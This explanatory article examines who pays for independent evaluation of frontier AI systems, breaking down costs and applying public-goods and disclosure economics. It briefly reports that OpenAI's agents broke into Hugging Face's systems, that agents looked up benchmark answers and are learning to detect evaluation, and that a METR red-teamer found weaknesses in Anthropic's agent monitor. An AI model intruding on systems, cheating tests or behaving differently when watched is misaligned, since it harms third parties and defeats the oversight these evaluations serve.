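# Who should pay for third-party evaluation of frontier AI systems

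## What third-party evaluation is and who pays for it now

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation that is neither the developer of an AI system nor the developer's customer tests the system or examines the developer's safety practices. The developer is the company that trains the system and controls access to it. The evaluator may be a nonprofit, a commercial firm or a government body. Most evaluations cover "frontier" systems, the most capable of their day, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The evaluator writes a report, which the public may see in full, in a shortened version or not at all.

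Developers also test their own systems. Outsiders can add specialist knowledge (a biosecurity group knows things about pathogens that a software company may not) and a judgement independent of the company selling the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything behind its safety decisions, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can review that material and report their conclusions publicly.

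Few organisations carry out third-party evaluations of frontier AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 survey of the field, lists a small number of specialised private evaluators, among them METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a small number of government agencies. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, put the worldwide total at a few dozen. These organisations have to pay for staff and computing, and there is no agreement on who should cover those costs.

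### What an evaluator does

A capability test measures what a model can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) runs a well-known one, the time-horizon evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists it among the outside tests of GPT-5. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

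A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model hold up when someone tries to defeat them. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to detect harmful behaviour by its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

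Evaluators also review risk reports, in which a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reviewers follow the argument from the evidence to the conclusion and look for weak inferences or unstated assumptions. They don't need to run new tests to do this.

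Some third-party evaluation is close to ordinary contracting. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, lists three functions for outside assessment: confirming the developer's own results, testing its safety claims by different methods, and supplementing its staff when they lack the expertise or are too few. The Forum says that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing a tailored assessment or adding capacity in a busy period. A developer has an obvious reason to pay for extra staff, but it is much less clear that it should also pay someone to check its claims on behalf of everyone else.

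Until recently, evaluators did nearly all of this work from outside the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators typically queried a version of the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and saw little of the developer's live internal systems. An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the developer for a period, with access to those systems and the people who run them.

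### Three things that can carry a price

The cost of an evaluation can mean the cost of the evaluator's work, of its access to the model, or of the report. Each can have a different price and a different payer, and much of the confusion about who is "independent" comes from treating them as one cost.

A hypothetical evaluation that costs $1.5 million could be paid for in different ways. If the developer pays the evaluator the full amount and the evaluator posts its report online, anyone can read the report for free. If thirty banks instead each pay $50,000 to read the report, their fees cover the full cost. If the developer lets the evaluator use the model for free, the developer bears some of the cost even though no one is billed for it.

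That last case is common. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units of text by which developers meter the use of a model. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but it accepts API credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Credits are worth money, so an evaluator that relies on them has something to lose. METR has disclosed, in a statement quoted by NPR, that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

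Money also cannot remove some limits on access. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days for testing. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and then got four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A donor could not have bought the other 16 days, because only OpenAI could grant them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluation happens when a developer opts in to it or commissions and pays for it, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Changing who pays will therefore not by itself make an evaluator independent, because the developer will still control access.

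Finally, a report that would be free to read may never be published. Reuters reported that evaluators with the most limited of Anthropic's three levels of access, currently including SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish.

### The five possible payers

An evaluation can be funded by the developer, readers of the report, donors, or a government. It can also be funded by a pooled fund, which collects money from several developers and pays it out through a separate body that chooses the evaluators. Each of these arrangements has at least a rough example today.

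- Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as CNBC (2026) reported.
- Investors buy work from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Support us* page lists consultations for Bridgewater Associates and research for Sequoia Capital Global Equities.
- Donors such as Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences are among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group that announced its 2025 commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).
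- The British government runs the UK AI Security Institute, one of the few public evaluators that *Frontier AI Auditing* names.
- The AI Safety Fund, to which several developers contribute, is apparently the source of the grants to Apollo Research, Faculty and SecureBio that Longterm Wiki lists.

Two of these examples fit only loosely. The investors on Epoch AI's list bought advice and research on trends in AI rather than reports on whether a particular model is safe. The grants to Apollo Research and the others paid for research projects, such as building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. That work is useful to evaluators, but funding it is different from a pooled fund choosing an evaluator and sending it to examine one of the fund's contributors. Proposals to have readers or pooled funds pay for evaluation itself have mostly not yet been put into practice.

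Investors also fund some evaluators, but this only postpones the question of who pays, because they expect their money back with a return, which has to come from someone's later payments. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC.

An evaluator can have more than one payer. Epoch AI has worked for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for the European Union's AI Office and for investment firms. Whether this mix protects an organisation's independence depends on how much of its funding comes from each client, which a list of clients does not show.

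### Tracing evaluations to their funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the most systematic attempt to identify who runs and funds current evaluations. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. The paper traces every evaluation cited in those cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders.

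This yielded 519 evaluations, of which 68% were internal, meaning the developer had tested its own model. That leaves about 166 external evaluations, or a little over two per system card. The paper calls this external layer thin. It also reports that the same evaluators appear in different companies' cards, and that some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources also repeatedly funds the evaluators, and the concentration is significantly greater than chance allocation alone would produce. With so few evaluators and funders, some overlap would appear even if every funder chose its recipients at random, so repeated names alone would be weak evidence of concentration.

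The practical worry is that evaluators who look like separate checks may share a funder, and that a change in one large funder's priorities could affect several of them at once. The paper argues that its findings strengthen the case for greater transparency, a wider funder base and stronger bridging institutions. The call for transparency follows quite directly. The case for a wider funder base also depends on the premise that concentrated funding harms the evaluations or threatens their survival, which a map of who funds whom cannot establish. Funding might be concentrated simply because few people with money have taken an interest so far.

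The map is also limited, as its authors acknowledge, to what evaluators and funders disclose. An undisclosed payment from a developer would make an evaluator look more independent than it is, while an outside test that no system card mentions would make outside testing look less extensive than it is. These errors skew the map in different directions, and nobody can say which is larger. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

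The 68% figure is a share of the evaluations that developers chose to cite. It does not measure money or effort, since a quick benchmark run and a month of expert work each count once. It may also miss tests that evaluators do on their own initiative. For example, METR tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025), but the map includes such a test only if a developer cites it in a system card.

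Outside evaluation is evidently not marginal in every area. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML paper, covers matters such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour. It examines 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party evaluation sources, and describes the developers' reporting as sparse and often superficial. One plausible reason for the larger outside role is that researchers can often test a public model for bias without permission, whereas testing an unreleased model for its use in weapons development requires the developer's cooperation. If so, the small amount of outside evaluation in the system cards reflects limited access as well as limited funding.

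### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

While outside evaluation was small and occasional, donations and free computing could cover much of the cost, and the lack of a general funding arrangement did little visible damage. That changed in September 2026. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and several large developers signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. CNBC reported in October that the question of how to fund those evaluators was still unanswered. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the broadcaster.

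When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly as an embedded evaluator, it gave the importance and urgency of the work as its reason. It conceded that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted.

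By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the team at Anthropic alone is more than a tenth of them. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A nonprofit can fit one employee's three-week test into its annual budget, but a permanent team at every large developer would need recurring income.

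## Working out what an evaluation costs

How much recurring income an evaluator needs depends on what its evaluations cost, and the published figures understate the total. Evaluators fairly often publish what they spent on running the system under test, but they say much less about what they spent on salaries, building tests, security and lawyers.

How often each cost recurs also matters. An evaluator pays for some things once per test suite (a set of tests run together) and for others again with every model. Each additional reader of the report adds almost no cost.

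### Costs that come once per test suite

Even an existing test takes work to set up. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) run AI agents through a range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They say in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for the job.

Writing a new test can cost far more. A client asked EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At those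 prices, the flaws for a ten-flaw test would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model on it. This is a rough figure based on one executive's estimate, and his company sells this kind of work.

Many suites also need paid human experts, because a model's score is hard to interpret without scores from skilled people on the same tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that METR's research-engineering benchmark, RE-Bench, used 71 expert attempts. With a limit of eight hours per attempt, that is up to 568 hours of expert time, which would cost about $114,000 at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour.

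Some comparisons are cheaper. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered participants $150 each for four and a half hours of difficult mathematics, plus a share of a $10,000 prize pool for the top performers. The guaranteed pay was about $33 an hour. People may accept that rate for an afternoon of interesting problems with leading mathematicians, but a working virologist probably wouldn't.

Evaluators have to keep updating their test suites. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 mathematical problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved in August 2026. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of them, a quarter of the suite, had solutions, many from a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Later models may have those solutions in their training data, so Epoch AI can compare them fairly only on the remaining problems.

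*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers a simple model of how test items become less useful. An item's power to tell good models apart is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals ability, because an item that every model passes or every model fails doesn't help the evaluator distinguish between them. As c rises, the evaluator has to keep buying items of difficulty close to c. If harder items cost disproportionately more to write, the cost of keeping the suite useful grows faster than the models improve.

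The first half of this argument fits the Erdős case well. The accelerating cost is an assumption, and the evidence for it comes from one hiring platform. Professionals there earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and that premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. So harder judgement costs more, but this doesn't show that the cost accelerates. AI can also make tests cheaper to build. Epoch AI had AI systems translate 18 of its 68 problem statements into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and a mathematician then reviewed the translations.

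### Costs that come back with every model

Staff have to rerun the tests on each new model and then work out whether to believe the results. Kapoor and colleagues used AI tools to inspect their agents' logs and found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found a leak of test data in one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and had to throw out that scaffold's results after paying for the runs. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to tell when someone is evaluating them. If so, checking results will take more staff time per model, even if running the tests gets easier.

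Human grading can be another repeated cost. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on mathematicians' unpublished results, a pool of 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that this work must be repeated for every new system. Their own benchmark requires proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, but a model may find a correct argument and fail to express it in Lean. Choices like this shift spending between the suite's budget and the budget for each model, so two evaluators can quote very different prices for testing one more model even if they are equally efficient.

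Secure facilities and legal work have the least public price information. An evaluator that handles pathogen data or unreleased models needs controlled computers and premises, which can serve several evaluations. It also needs an isolated place to run agents. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, during OpenAI's safety testing, showed that the risk is real. Lawyers have to settle confidentiality, publication and liability with each developer, and sometimes again for each model.

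Once an evaluation report exists, sharing it with another reader costs almost nothing. Preparing a private briefing or a redacted version takes some staff time, but nobody has to repeat the testing. Sharing the test records can also save other evaluators money. Hugging Face's article describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for overlapping runs of the same benchmarks, because hardly anyone publishes detailed outputs that others could reuse.

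### What model usage costs

HAL is a good place to start because its costs and workload are both public. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 for each attempt at a task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of the benchmarks at roughly $800.

These figures cover only computing. If each of the nine benchmarks took one person-week to set up, and employing a person cost $450,000 a year (an invented figure), the set-up would cost about $78,000, nearly twice the computing bill. The paper's 31 authors presumably spent far more than nine person-weeks on it.

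The $40,000 also bought only one pass through the tests. Agents' results vary between runs, and Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight. Running HAL's whole programme eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Researchers have cut the computing needed for simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the comparable reduction for agent benchmarks is only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

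Spending more can also change an evaluation's result. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reported results for five models, each with one attempt at each of the benchmark's 68 problems. An attempt ended when it reached $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and the number of solved problems rose to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

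Spending eleven times as much produced three more solutions, one of which cost $617, more than twice the original limit. This matters little for a mathematics benchmark, but it is a serious problem for a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, because an evaluator with a small budget could report that the model can't do something it could have done for another $300. The amount spent on model usage therefore depends partly on how thorough the evaluator chooses to be.

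The price of running one of the larger indices, which combine several benchmarks into one score, can vary several-fold. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs such an index, put the cost of a full run on Claude Opus 4.5 at about $1,500 in November 2025. In 2026, The Decoder reported $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5. The rise reflects changes to the index as well as to the models, so it doesn't show how much the price of the same evaluation has increased.

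Since June 2026 the company has also published a cost per task, which is the total bill divided by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In July, *Opus 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported $2.03 per task for Claude Opus 5 at its strongest setting and $2.75 for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis gives $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. Longer tasks cost more. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task on a test of extended office work, almost nine times its average on the index.

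Evaluators can control part of the cost through the model's effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1 has five settings, and the highest uses 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), dropping from the highest setting to the next one down cuts the cost per task from $3.76 to $2.72 and the score from 66 to 65. An evaluator ranking models for office use should probably choose the lower of these two settings, but one looking for the most dangerous thing a model can do has reason to pay for the highest.

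The developer under evaluation sets the prices that the evaluator pays, so it can raise or lower the evaluator's bill. Anthropic cut what it charges for rereading text that its system has already processed and stored. This saved about $1.40 per task on Fable 5.1, more than a quarter of the roughly $5.16 that each task would otherwise have cost.

The same kind of stored text can make published cost figures badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a study of coding agents, recalculated the cost of one run from its records and got $41.76. The published figure was $489.29, 11.7 times as much, because the two calculations treated stored text differently.

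### How fast the bill is rising

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to measure the trend directly. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the token prices at the time, taken from archived Artificial Analysis web pages. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They did this for three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software repair, and then looked at the cost of running whichever model held the record at each point.

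That cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Both can happen because the record-holders use so many more tokens. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much computing, the new record-holder costs ten times as much to run. A frontier evaluator has to test each new record-holder, so it benefits little when last year's abilities become cheaper.

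The 3- to 18-fold range is wide and rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The three benchmarks are also much simpler than a modern safety evaluation. Average costs across all models stayed flat or rose more slowly. Budgeting for an 18-fold rise every year would be unreasonable, but assuming flat usage costs also looks risky.

### An invented evaluation for $1.5 million

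Suppose an evaluator assigns six people to assess one frontier model for four months. Each person costs $450,000 a year to employ, including salary, benefits and overheads, so the team costs 6 × $450,000 × 4/12, or $900,000. The evaluator also spends $300,000 on model usage, $200,000 on human experts who attempt the tasks for comparison, and $100,000 on security and legal work. The total is $1.5 million.

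These numbers are invented, though the usage figure is of the same order as the $220,000 that Epoch AI's attempts with Astra cost. Four months is much longer than the few days of access some evaluators get before a release, but the team would spend most of that time preparing tests beforehand and analysing results afterwards.

At the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, model usage would triple in a single year. It would then cost as much as the staff, and the total would rise to $2.1 million. If the developer supplies the usage free, the evaluator needs only $1.2 million in cash, however much it uses the model.

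| Invented example | Base case | Usage triples | Usage is free | Usage triples and is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Model usage paid in cash | $300,000 | $900,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Human experts | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Security and legal work | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cash needed | $1.5 million | $2.1 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
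| Value of free usage | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Full cost | $1.5 million | $2.1 million | $1.5 million | $2.1 million |

Evaluating a second model would cost less, because the evaluator could reuse the test suite. If the team spends half its time building tests, then $450,000 of staff time and the $200,000 for human experts are one-time costs of the suite, and the other $850,000 is spent again on each model. The average cost across n models is $850,000 + $650,000/n, which is $1.175 million for two models and $980,000 for five.

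That saving can easily shrink. If usage has tripled by the time the second model arrives, testing it costs $1.45 million, almost as much as building the tests and evaluating the first model combined. And if the suite is only useful for two models, the average cost per model never falls to the figure for five.

### Two common costing errors

One error is to leave out the cost of developing the tests. A funder might see the $850,000 bill for the invented evaluator's second assessment and offer that amount for every later model. The evaluator could keep operating for a while, but it would have no money to replace the tests when models became too capable for them.

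The mistake is easy to make because someone else has often already paid for the tests. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI sponsored the original benchmark and then commissioned harder problems. The cost of running a model on FrontierMath doesn't include that money. Likewise, the $20,000 for the Erdős run doesn't include the mathematician Thomas Bloom's work cataloguing and choosing the problems, or the work of writing 50 of the 68 statements in Lean. Those 50 came from an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains, so a developer had helped make the test possible before Epoch AI ran any models.

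The other error is to count compute credits as zero. In the invented example, this makes the evaluation look $300,000 cheaper than it is and hides the 20% of the full cost that the developer is covering. If usage triples, the developer's share rises to 43%, but the evaluator still needs $1.2 million in cash. An evaluator that records only cash could therefore become far more dependent on a developer without its budget showing it.

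Supplying the credits probably costs the developer less than their list price. The list price is still the better figure for judging the evaluator's dependence, since the evaluator would have to pay roughly that much if the developer withdrew the credits.

Evaluators should record the number and type of tokens along with the dollar value, because prices change and people get them wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom had to test Astra before OpenAI published the model's prices, so they metered it at an older model's rates. Astra cost about twice as much, and attempts that were supposed to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. On those figures, the run's usage was worth about $37,000, not $20,000. They could correct the scores because they had kept the token counts.

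## Who benefits from an evaluation, and what a market leaves unpaid

An evaluation that costs $1.5 million is worth doing if the people it helps gain more than $1.5 million in total. But they may not pay for it, because each person's gain may be far smaller than the cost, and people who expect to read the report for free have little reason to contribute.

In the invented example, the report is worth $0.6 million to the developer, which can fix the flaws it describes and reassure its customers. A thousand businesses use the model, and the report is worth $1,000 to each because it helps them decide which tasks to trust the model with. Another five million people don't use the model but could suffer if it caused a serious accident. The evaluation makes such an accident a little less likely, which is worth 40 cents to each of them.

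| Invented example | Number | Value to each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | $600,000 | $0.6 million |
| Business customers | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1.0 million |
| Other people | 5,000,000 | $0.40 | $2.0 million |
| Everyone | | | $3.6 million |

The benefits exceed the cost by $2.1 million. But the developer would lose $0.9 million if it paid the full cost, and no other party's benefit is close to that cost.

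### Adding up the benefits

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the standard test for such cases in a 1954 paper, *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. It defines goods that many people can use at once as those where one person's use causes "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. KEI's *Social Goods*, a collection of extracts, includes two of his examples, an outdoor circus and national defence.

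Only one person can eat a sandwich, so it is worth making if that person values it at more than it costs. Everyone can read the same report, so the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of all the benefits. If n people gain b₁, b₂, …, bₙ and the good costs C, it is worth providing when

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > C.

The same reasoning applies to how thorough an evaluation should be. More testing is worthwhile as long as everyone's combined gain from it exceeds the extra cost.

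Free riding may still prevent the evaluation. Once the evaluator posts the report online, a business can read it whether or not it paid. Samuelson saw that each person then gains by pretending to care less about the shared good than they do and letting others pay for it.

A voluntary deal in the invented example would be very fragile. The developer and its customers together gain $1.6 million, slightly more than the $1.5 million cost, so in principle they could pay for the evaluation without public help. If the developer put in its full $600,000, the thousand customers would have to find $900,000, or $900 each for a report worth $1,000 to them. But if 101 of them refuse, the other 899 can't raise $900,000 even by paying the full $1,000 each. Each business can also see that its own $900 will almost certainly not decide whether the evaluation is funded. Collecting 40 cents from each of the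 other five million people would probably cost more than it raised.

Asking people how much they value the report doesn't solve this problem. A Quinnipiac University poll cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* found that 86% of Americans favour mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slows down. That is strong support, but respondents didn't have to pay for the standards they supported. People who expect to pay have a reason to understate how much they value the report, while people who expect someone else to pay can safely exaggerate. The $2.0 million for the general public is the largest number in the table, and in a real evaluation it would therefore also be the hardest to estimate.

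Esposito and Zhang apply the same idea to companies that build benchmarks. The best investment for society maximises V(B) − C(I), where I is the money invested in a benchmark, C(I) is the cost of that investment, B is how well the benchmark measures what it should, and V(B) is what that is worth to everyone. A private producer maximises αV(B) − C(I), where α is the fraction of the value it can capture. Because α is less than 1, the producer invests less than would be best for society.

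If the developer in the invented example were deciding, α, its share of the total benefits, would be 0.6/3.6, or one-sixth. Suppose another $100,000 of testing would add $300,000 to the total benefits, shared in the same proportions. The developer would gain only $50,000, less than the testing costs, so it would turn down the extra testing. An evaluation can therefore easily be too shallow even when somebody does commission one.

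### Why information is hard to sell

An evaluator could try to prevent free riding by keeping the report private and charging people to read it. This is difficult because, as Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

An evaluator might offer to sell a bank a finished report on a model, and the bank would ask what the report contains. If the evaluator answers that strangers can trick the model into approving payments, the bank has most of what it wanted for free, but if the evaluator refuses to answer, the bank has to guess whether the report is worth buying.

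Arrow suggested that buyers might base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past. This helps evaluators with a long record, but the bank will then offer as much for a dull report as for an alarming one. It may buy reports it doesn't need and turn down one it needs.

Any buyer can also copy the report at almost no cost and resell it for less than the evaluator charges. The law can forbid copying, but buyers tend to reveal the information when they act on it. If several banks buy the report and then stop using the model, other banks can work out roughly what was in it.

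The paradox is much weaker when a client orders an evaluation in advance, because nobody knows the result yet and the evaluator can't reveal it in the sales pitch. Arrow compared research contracts to professional services, in which the seller promises its best judgement rather than a particular result. Developers can hire evaluators on those terms without much difficulty, but selling finished reports to readers runs into the paradox.

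Even when an evaluation sells, any substantial price keeps out people who would have benefited, though serving another reader costs almost nothing. Arrow reasoned that the best price for existing information is the cost of sending it, which leaves nothing to pay for producing it. He concluded that a government or another nonprofit body would have to finance research if society wanted the right amount of it. His conclusion applies fairly well to evaluation, which also produces information. He admitted that such a body would struggle to know how much to spend, and that problem applies to evaluation too.

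### Why a developer might publish anyway

Perhaps nobody needs to arrange payment for evaluations, because a developer with a safe model will want to prove that it is safe. Two economists formalized this idea in the same year.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent or make any true statement, such as "there are at least six apples in the box". Buyers reason that if the box held seven, the seller would have claimed at least seven and charged more, so they assume it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they assume an unlabelled box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the exact number. This holds even if the seller has no competitors and will never see the buyers again.

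The same reasoning can apply to AI developers. In another invented example, five developers privately hold safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers pay in proportion to the score they expect, and publishing a score is free.

1. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 50. The developer with 90 publishes its score.
2. The average of the remaining four is 40, so the developers with 70 and 50 publish too.
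3. The average of the last two is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Customers now know that the only silent developer is the one with 10.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't falsify them. In his model the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing information is bad, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

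Unravelling depends on conditions that frontier AI often doesn't meet. If those conditions held, AI companies would commission and publish evaluations without outside pressure. Some do publish third-party results in their system cards.

### When silence pays

One condition is that disclosure has no expense or other downside. An AI developer may have to pay an outside evaluator before anyone believes its score, and the report could reveal commercial secrets or help attackers.

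Suppose that publishing costs 25 points. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish, since they keep 65 and 45. The developer with 50 would keep only 25. If it stays silent like the developers with 30 and 10, customers pay all three for their average, which is 30. It therefore stays silent, unravelling stops, and customers can't tell a mediocre developer from the worst one. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 work on costly disclosure follows the same logic, in which only news good enough to outweigh the cost is worth reporting.

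*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) models a market in which sellers disclose more than is good for society. The best policy in that model is to subsidise sales made without disclosure, which is nearly the opposite of the government forcing everyone to publish. Jovanovic warned that the results seem to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that sellers can't misrepresent their products.

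Disclosure can be excessive when a seller spends money on it just to win customers from a rival. In the invented example, if the developer's $0.6 million came entirely from sales taken from competitors, it would be a loss to them and shouldn't count towards the total. The remaining $3.0 million would still be twice the cost. But if an evaluation does little beyond changing who gets the sale, the developer's willingness to pay is a poor guide to whether the evaluation is worth doing.

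Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom assumed that buyers can detect withholding, and he mentioned but didn't pursue the case where they can't verify how much the seller knows. Outsiders often can't tell whether a private test of an AI model took place.

Return to the case where publishing is free, and suppose that the five scores are equally likely but half of all developers have no test result at all. A silent developer might be untested, with an expected score of 50, or it might be hiding a 30 or a 10. Customers' best estimate is then

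(0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.7 ≈ 41,

where 0.2 is the chance that a developer has a test result and it is one of the two lowest. The developer with a 30 does better by staying quiet, because customers can't distinguish it from one that never ran a test. A public record of every evaluation, made when the work begins, would take away that cover.

Customers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a salesman has. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. By this logic, a reader of a system card should assume that any omitted test result is no better than the worst one included. Probably few customers read system cards that way.

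A developer that chooses its own test can reveal even less. In a model by Shishkin (2023), the party seeking evidence picks a pass/fail test, which shows only whether quality is above a threshold. A customer who learns only that an AI system passed such a test can't tell by how much. In Shishkin's model, how the party adjusts the threshold when evidence becomes more reliable depends on whether others can see that it is seeking evidence.

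### Harm to people who buy nothing

Unravelling works through the price that customers pay. A company that uses a model to process invoices will pay less if it suspects that the model makes mistakes on them. It may not care whether the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The five million other people in the invented example care about accidents, but they aren't buying anything, so they can't punish a silent developer by paying less.

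Grossman also considered products whose quality is hard to verify but whose failures are easy to see, such as cars that break down. Sellers can then offer a warranty, and buyers will be suspicious of sellers who don't. An AI developer could promise to compensate its customers when a model fails, but this warranty wouldn't cover outsiders, who have no contract with the developer.

Liability law can do for outsiders some of what a warranty does for customers. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses when someone who might cause harm has a reason to find out how large the risk is. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it weighs the cost of investigating against all the harm and investigates as much as society would want.

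In the invented example, suppose the 40 cents represents a reduction of one in 10,000 in a person's chance of losing $4,000. The accident would do $20 billion of damage across five million people. A developer that had to pay for all of it would value the reduction in risk at $2.0 million. Together with the $0.6 million it gains anyway, that makes the evaluation worth $2.6 million to the developer, so it would willingly pay $1.5 million.

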